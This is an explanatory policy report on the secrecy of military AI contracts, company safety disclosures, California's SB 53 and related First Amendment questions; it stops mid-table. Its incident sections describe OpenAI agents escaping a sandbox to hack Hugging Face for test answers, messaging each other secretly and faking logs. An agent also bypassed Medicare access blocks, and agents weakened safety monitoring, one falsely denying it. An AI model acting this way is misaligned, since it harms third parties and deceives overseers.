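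In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network agreement. Officials also released the version containing "minimal refusal rates" and later disowned it, so requesters can't be sure they have received the record they asked for.

Other requesters have received much less. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000, far less than the four agreements were worth, to a company that does generative AI work for the government, then answered a request with entire pages of redactions. How much a requester learns seems to depend not only on how sensitive the record is but also on the office, the subject and whether she can afford a lawyer.

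### Whether the release did any harm

OpenAI and the Pentagon both complained that the Pentagon had handed over the wrong version of a document, but neither told The Intercept that the release had endangered anyone. Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't comment. The release might have embarrassed OpenAI, but FOIA has no exemption for embarrassment to a company.

The absence of known harm is only modest evidence that the released parts were safe, because an intelligence service that learned something useful would keep quiet about it, and only a few months have passed. It also doesn't show that the redactions were unnecessary, since the Pentagon had already removed the passages that officials thought dangerous.

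There is better evidence about the clauses themselves. Officials could have redacted the agreements' purposes, information-sharing terms and joint exercises, but they decided that the public could read them. That would make it awkward for the Pentagon to argue that the same kinds of clauses in the next agreement have to stay secret. The Pentagon could also have published these clauses in July 2025, so that the public had a chance to discuss them before the dispute with Anthropic and before OpenAI's models reached classified networks.

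### Spending data and AI inventories

The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 requires the government to publish its awards in a searchable database, now USAspending.gov. A typical entry shows the recipient, the agency, the amount, the dates and a brief description. The Pentagon also posts daily notices of its larger awards. People can learn from these sources that a deal exists, without filing a records request.

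The data leaves out classified awards and the text of contracts, and the Pentagon's entries generally appear about 90 days late. If an agency buys through a reseller, the entry may name only the reseller, and the description can be as uninformative as the "AI platform training" in OpenAI's Cyber Command contract.

The Pentagon's announcement of its May 2026 deals was no clearer about products. Nvidia, for example, makes chips as well as language models and tools for building them, and SiliconANGLE (2026) could not tell which products the deals covered.

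Civilian agencies must tell the public more about how they use AI. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires each agency to list its AI uses at least once a year and post a public version. An entry covers the system's purpose and whether the agency considers it high-impact. An official's use of a model to screen benefit claims should appear on the list, even if the agency got the model with its office software.

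The rule exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and it doesn't cover national security systems at any agency. Suppose an immigration office and a military command both use a language model to analyse location records. The immigration office would normally have to list the use, subject to exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information, but the military command would not. The 2024 national security memorandum requires separate inventories, but they aren't public.

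An inventory also omits the terms that govern each use. A reader can learn that an agency uses Claude to summarise case files, but not whether Anthropic agreed to relax its policy for that agency.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important. Buyers can sue over false or misleading statements in a registration statement, which gives a company a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't check every claim, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the Commission has not judged the prospectus's accuracy.

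Anthropic made its S-1 filing public on 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock market listing in November. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including the dispute with the Pentagon, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that it could suffer "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers could delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra contractual protections.

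Reuters had seen the prospectus earlier in the month. Its report, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order to stop using its products and the Pentagon's designation. The company also told investors about a separate clash in June, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions.

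Anthropic also cautioned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). These disclosures show investors, more candidly than any usage policy does, that use restrictions have commercial downsides.

These warnings concern what the restrictions might cost Anthropic's shareholders. Someone worried about surveillance would need the restrictions' wording, which securities law rarely requires a company to publish. A company generally has to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business only if its business substantially depends on that contract. It can redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as private, a standard much like the one in *Argus Leader*. Another rule forbids companies to include classified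 information in a registration statement.

Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $200 million agreement is less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent, so Alphabet's investors might not need to know about it even if it affected millions of people. The same agreement could be important to a start-up's investors. A company with no public investors normally files no comparable disclosures.

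Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people its conduct affects, not only its shareholders. Delaware law also requires it to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated public benefit, which is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic could describe its government exceptions in that report, but the law doesn't require it to.

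### Publication without a request in Britain

By contrast, Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, generally requires public bodies to publish a copy of contracts worth more than £5 million, usually within 90 days of signing. They may withhold text to safeguard national security, but they may withhold sensitive commercial information only if there is an overriding public interest in doing so. American agencies don't have to apply this public interest test when they withhold information under Exemption 4.

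The British rule would work better for an agreement like GSA's with Anthropic than for one like the Pentagon's, because a ministry can exempt a contract from the Act entirely on national security grounds. A published contract can also have most of its pages blacked out, as NHS England's data-platform contract with Palantir did when it was released in 2023, before the Act took effect.

Britain's commitments on military AI are also hard to check. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examined efforts to speed up purchases in Ukraine, the United States and Britain. Even after interviewing officials and holding a closed workshop, they found it "difficult to establish" how such states apply their promises of responsible use when they buy. They recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and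 testing requirements. A state could publish these once for all its vendors without releasing any contracts.

Still, the British default lets a journalist in London wait for a contract to be published and then dispute the redactions, whereas The Intercept had to know what to ask for, find lawyers and sue before it could read any pages.

### How strongly the law protects each part of a contract

The table sorts the parts of a military AI contract by how strong the legal grounds are for withholding them. It reflects what the exemptions can reasonably support, and agencies often withhold more than that.

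| Part of the contract | Best legal ground for secrecy | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Exemption 1, if the relationship itself is classified | Weak for the companies the Pentagon has announced |
| Total value | Exemption 4, or Exemption 1 for a secret programme | Weak, because it is the government's own spending |
| Vehicle, such as an other transaction agreement | Almost none | Very weak |
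| Use clauses | Exemption 1, if a clause reveals a capability or a tactic | Weak for general permissions and bans, stronger for specific military uses |
| Oversight terms | Exemptions 1 and 4 | Weak for who decides, strong for how the monitoring works |
| Technical detail | Exemption 4, section 4021(i) and section 130 | Strong |
| Missions | Exemption 1 | Very strong |

A detailed price list deserves more protection than the total price, because a competitor could use the list to work out a vendor's costs. Technical detail also becomes less sensitive with age. Congress recognised this when it limited the special protection for proposals to five years, although other exemptions may still apply after that.

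The law and the Pentagon's practice differ most on use clauses. Few of these clauses would reveal a capability or a tactic, and an official could properly classify those that do and release the rest.

Oversight terms need the same division. The public could learn that a named office reviews violations, that OpenAI may suspend the model, and how much notice it must give, without learning which queries trigger an alert. FOIA requires agencies to separate text this way where they reasonably can. To defend blacking out an entire section, officials should have to convince a judge that it contains no sentence they could release.

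## What companies disclose about safety, and whether legal duties improve it

Public records and federal spending laws apply to AI companies only because they sell to the government. On safety, however, California and the European Union now tell frontier companies directly what to disclose, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Companies had been making voluntary promises on the same subjects for years, so safety reporting is the best available evidence of what a legal duty to disclose achieves. The early results are modest. California says its law did not apply to the best-known AI incident of 2026, and the new laws leave out most work for governments.

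### What companies published voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough measure of what companies told the public before these laws took effect. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many tasks. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its usage policy.

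A company gets a point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. The score measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their results, and these disputes raised scores by almost ten points on average.

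The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 37 of 2023. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The frontier companies did much worse. The last two columns of the table show the share of available points each earned for disclosing its usage policy and for disclosing its model's uses and users.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Usage policy | Uses and users |
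|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 100% | 29% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 80% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% | 14% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 40% | 14% |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 60% | 0% |

Scores have fallen since 2024 partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies approached for the index agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

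All 13 companies disclosed which uses they prohibit, but most disclosed little about who was using their models. One indicator is whether a company discloses its five largest government contracts. A company could have earned that point even if its contracts forbade disclosure, because the researchers generally award a point to companies that explain such a restriction. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models, and only three published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

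Wan and colleagues think customers explain some of the variation in scores. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risk, so they ask for assurances that few ChatGPT users would want. This may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that also serve consumers. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and publishing a model's risks could expose them to liability. Companies that release their models' weights scored higher on average, although Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did poorly. The Index scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all five came in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from an excellent one.

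IBM's score of 95 suggests that the other companies could disclose much more. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does. IBM estimated that one of its models cost about $10 million to build, so a competitor would gain less from its methods than from those behind a frontier model.

Companies that made promises to a government did not reliably publish evidence of keeping them either. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, covering subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had published themselves and found an average of only 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. They may have kept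 that promise in private, but outsiders couldn't tell because the White House had set up no way to check.

Asking companies a precise question in public improved disclosure somewhat. By the 2025 Index, eight of the 13 companies described how they guard against theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues say the Index led some of them to disclose this for the first time. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason to withhold other facts.

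The 2025 edition is still the latest, so the Index can't yet show whether the new laws made a difference. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored 11 points higher than the rest. But the code came out halfway through the scoring, so the gap is probably because the signatories were already more open.

### What the new laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Some contributors to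 the 2026 study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the companies' reports.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely. The EU's AI Act relies more on regulators. The table compares the three laws. Its first column is based on the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). "Operations" are the individual calculations used to train a model.

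| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
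| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Much the same documents | A summary of the training data |
| What goes only to a regulator | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and filings with a new state office | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
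| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | Much the same grounds | Trade secrets, and regulators must keep what they receive confidential |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

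The biggest change from the White House commitments is that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework or makes a false statement about following it. If the developer materially weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could not have deleted its ban on military use so quietly if the ban had been part of such a framework.

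Each company still writes its own framework, and the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. An earlier draft would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law requires a company only to explain how it uses third parties.

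The redaction rule is stricter than it looks in the table. A company that blacks out part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. OpenAI's redacted Pentagon agreement came with much less explanation.

The penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large, and a much smaller share for Google or Meta. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. The EU can impose much larger fines, although Wan and colleagues point out that its law requires little public disclosure. They do see one sign of the law's influence in Google's addition of harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the EU's code of practice listed it as a serious risk.

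### The gap for government work

SB 53 makes a developer list the "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of a new model. A ban that appears only in a Pentagon contract isn't generally applicable, and neither is an exception for the Pentagon. OpenAI can therefore comply by publishing its ordinary usage policy, as it was doing long before the law existed.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess what might go wrong when the military lawfully uses its model to choose targets. Mass surveillance would fall outside the definition in any case, because it needn't injure anyone or destroy property. The ban on false statements covers only claims about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its framework, so it wouldn't apply if a company made a misleading claim about its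 limits on surveillance.

Another clause removes any duty that "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract. If a company's agreement with the Pentagon required it to keep something secret, the company could probably follow the agreement instead of California's law. The word "strictly" should at least prevent a company from using a vague confidentiality clause as an excuse. California had reason to be cautious, since a state has little power over federal operations.

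A report required by SB 53 might still reveal that a special military model exists. The law requires a transparency report whenever a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party, and it has no exception for government customers. The "OpenAI Mission Models" in the disputed contract draft could meet that description if OpenAI modified them enough. The report would have to state the model's intended uses. OpenAI could redact these on national security grounds, but it would normally have to describe the redaction publicly. This is only one reading of the law, and the Pentagon could try to prevent the disclosure with a contract term.

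The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that companies also sell to civilians isn't exempt, so the developer of a model such as Claude still owes the European Commission general information about it. But the Act doesn't cover a targeting system that a European army builds on that model.

New York borrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and so did Illinois in a similar law. The wording of that definition mattered a great deal in the summer of 2026.

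### The hack that California's law did not cover

OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

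The public first heard of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until after someone had alerted the FBI.

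At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the incidents that the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A developer must otherwise report only if a model:

- deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring
- does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour
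- thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents might have met the deception condition. They thought the testing condition was arguably met too, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. They considered the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

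The evidence of deception became stronger later in August, after the official had spoken. Investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI research organisation, reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. People could still have disputed whether the incident met the law's condition on catastrophic risk. This is a serious weakness in the law, because officials may need a report to find out whether an incident must be reported.

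California would not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The state would have kept the report out of public records. From January 2027 it will produce a yearly summary of such reports without naming the companies.

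The public learned far more from OpenAI's account and from the outside investigators, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigators' work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. Their report therefore describes the agents' behaviour in much more detail than OpenAI's conduct.

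Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for incident reports when it passed. A lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable had happened. Rob Bonta, the attorney general and the only official who can sue under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack.

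The episode did change OpenAI's position. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also announced by late August that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The only evidence for this is OpenAI's own statement, but if it is accurate, OpenAI changed what it did because of a threshold it had set for itself, as SB 53's drafters hoped companies would.

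Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the warning signs in May.

Arnold and Llerena would rather widen the reporting duty so that companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures even if nobody is harmed. A company could send a brief notice while still dealing with the problem and give a full account later. They would also give officials the power to investigate and to update the list of reportable events. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs fuller information on serious incidents. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

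### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on the statistics site of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the delay was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

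OpenAI says it discovered the breach only in mid-August, when it reviewed older tests because of the Hugging Face hack. A reporting deadline wouldn't have helped during those first two months, because the deadlines in these laws start when a company discovers an incident. Only better monitoring would have led OpenAI to discover the breach sooner. A company that monitors its agents badly can obey such a law and still report very late.

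OpenAI then took almost four more weeks to tell Australia. It says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and it accepts it should have shared its early findings sooner. The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting. Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman that month and said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

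The Australian government was slow too. An official read the email on 11 September, but the agency took four days to tell the country's cyber-intelligence service and didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that internal messages show delays and worries in Canberra. The public found out by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) and other articles covered the government's announcement.

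SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of this breach either, since the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Even if it had, OpenAI would have sent the report to California. The law lets officials share incident reports with the federal government, the legislature and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. Developers should have a separate duty to warn the people whose systems their models have entered.

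By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, by Fortune's count. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement in July. Once one company admits a problem, its competitors may find it easier to do the same, or riskier to stay silent. But voluntary disclosure was still incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a May incident it had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website.

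A later case would be a good test of SB 53. On 20 October OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied it. This looks much more like deception aimed at a developer than the Hugging Face hack did. OpenAI could still argue that the case didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outsiders may never learn whether the company filed a report.

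### Anthropic's proposal for a federal standard

In July 2025, two months before SB 53 became law, Anthropic proposed a similar national standard. It would have covered only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. Each developer would publish a framework for managing severe risks, along with a summary of its tests and safeguards whenever it released a model. Lying about following the framework would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws could protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic argued that detailed government standards would soon be out of date because testing methods change within months.

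David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic that October of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy". He was attacking its lobbying in general, which he blamed for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. The charge is weaker against this proposal, because its revenue threshold would have exempted most start-ups. It is stronger when applied to competition among large companies, because Anthropic already published most of what its proposal required, while a company as closed as xAI would have had to do much more new work.

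People who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's proposal contained neither and relied on companies to certify their own compliance, so it would have dealt with lying better than with honest mistakes. Anthropic has since moved closer to Calvin's position, as Amodei now supports mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories.

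The proposal would not have helped with government contracts because, like SB 53, it dealt with severe risks from models and did not cover the terms of a company's agreements with particular customers.

### When disclosure rules change conduct

The AI laws are too new to show whether publication makes companies behave more safely, but economists have studied comparable rules in other industries for decades. Some of those rules worked well. Since the late 1990s, larger American water utilities have had to mail their customers a yearly report on contaminants. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) found that the rule cut violations at larger utilities in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by even more.

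Most of those customers couldn't switch to another water company. The utilities seem to have improved because customers could complain, and perhaps because managers didn't want to mail out bad news. This is encouraging for rules on military AI, because people under surveillance can't escape it by switching companies either. But the water reports compared measured contaminants with a legal limit. Under SB 53 each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so a reader can't easily tell whether Google's result is better than OpenAI's.

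Where the information appears also matters. A 2010 law made American mining companies include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the government already posted the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that citations at the affected mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The financial reports put the records in front of investors, who could press managers about them. Disclosing an AI company's exceptions for government customers might likewise have much more effect in its usage policy or annual report, where people already look, than on an obscure help page.

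Publishing scores can also tempt people to improve their scores without improving their work. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgeons, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals had avoided some of the sickest patients, who then did worse. An AI company could respond to a disclosure rule in the same way, by testing for fewer dangers or choosing easier tests. SB 53 is open to this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risks from internal use but sets no minimum for what a company must assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments.

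Even popular examples of successful disclosure can be weaker than they look. In 1998 Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the data and found no good evidence of the health benefit, partly because an unrelated salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. Scores may also have risen because inspectors became more generous once a low grade could ruin a business. Longer safety frameworks or higher Transparency Index scores could mislead people in the same way unless someone also counts safety incidents.

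In the water and mining cases, the information reached people who could put pressure on a named company. California's incident reports instead go to an emergency office that can't fine anyone, and the yearly summary will omit the names of the companies involved. Water utilities would have faced little pressure from their customers if they had reported violations this way.

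## Whether the state may compel disclosure, or punish a company for speaking

In the United States, courts can strike down a disclosure law that violates the First Amendment, which limits what a government can order a company to say. xAI relied on this limit to resist publishing facts about its training data. The First Amendment also forbids officials to punish a company for what it chooses to say, and Anthropic relied on that protection after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk.

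### How courts judge compelled speech

When a law dictates what someone must say, American courts normally apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest.

Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to give its customers facts. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. A state may demand "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other aims, such as public health.

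The Supreme Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

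*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to the AI debate because it concerned reports on a company's own policies. A California law required large social media companies to post their terms of service and to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how those terms defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, found that requiring reports on those categories probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that a company would have to reveal its opinions on contested questions, in categories the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and gave up that part of the law, but the duty to post terms of service remained.

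### Three possible duties for AI companies

A law requiring a company to publish its usage policy would very probably be constitutional. The policy sets out the terms of the company's own service, and the state has a good reason to require that customers be told the rules.

A duty to publish exceptions is also defensible, but a company would have better arguments against it. Whether any customer is exempt from a ban on weapons work is a fact about the company's own service. But it is also a fact about a customer's contract, and the company could argue that military AI is as controversial as abortion. The Ninth Circuit rejected a broad version of that argument in *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), a case about mobile phone warnings, holding that a factual statement isn't controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue.

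Whether a court upholds such a duty could depend on its wording. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down a federal rule that made companies say their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that financed war in the Congo. The judges objected that this forced a company to confess moral responsibility for the war. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring a company to disclose which prohibitions it has relaxed for government customers, without making it describe those customers as dangerous.

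A duty to explain how a company judges risk is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because risk assessments contain opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content and enlisting them as censors. An AI company could raise the same objection to a required report on whether its model might spread extremist ideas.

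The argument is weaker for a report on whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a power grid, because the state would be asking about a product's dangerous abilities, not which opinions users should see. The state could reduce the legal risk further by requiring test methods and results instead of a general essay on safety. SB 53 falls somewhere between the two, since each developer chooses its own thresholds.

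xAI tested a more factual duty when it sued California in December 2025. The state's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of the datasets behind a generative model, including their sources and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI argued that this compelled its speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He found that xAI hadn't shown which trade secrets the law would expose, and saw the law as asking for facts about datasets instead of opinions on them. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a company needs more than a general claim of secrecy.

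No company seems to have brought a similar case against SB 53. The largest developers have little reason to, since they already published much of what it requires and OpenAI now wants it strengthened. A company might be more willing to sue once the attorney general tries to fine it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state AI laws by passing a federal statute. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

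In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered onerous. The order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a preemption law.

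An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency with the necessary authority, or a court victory. In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January. Companies fairly object to following fifty different sets of rules, but Congress could resolve that as easily by setting one strong disclosure standard as by overriding the state rules and setting none.

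### Whether a state could demand a federal contract

California probably couldn't make OpenAI publish its Pentagon agreement. States may apply general laws to federal contractors, but under the Constitution they may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against the companies it deals with. They also can't declassify federal secrets. A law aimed at Pentagon contracts would be easy to challenge on these grounds, and SB 53 already doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

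States have tried to compel similar disclosures before. After newspapers reported in 2006 that phone companies were helping the National Security Agency collect Americans' records, officials in several states began asking the companies what they had shared. The federal government sued to stop them. A judge in San Francisco at first refused to end the investigations, but in 2008 Congress barred states from investigating such help or requiring companies to disclose it. The ban covers providers of communications and remote computing services that assist intelligence agencies, so it might cover some AI companies too.

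A state could more easily defend a rule that covers all customers. It could require every frontier company to state whether its published policy applies to everyone, and to correct the policy if it doesn't. That rule would regulate what a company tells the public in California without restricting what the Pentagon may do.

### How the Pentagon designated Anthropic twice

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns whether the state may punish a company for speaking. Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of the facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its use restrictions but kept its two red lines.

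On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. He said he would designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, and that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

The next afternoon Trump issued his order to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

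The Pentagon then relied on two statutes with slightly different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, and filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
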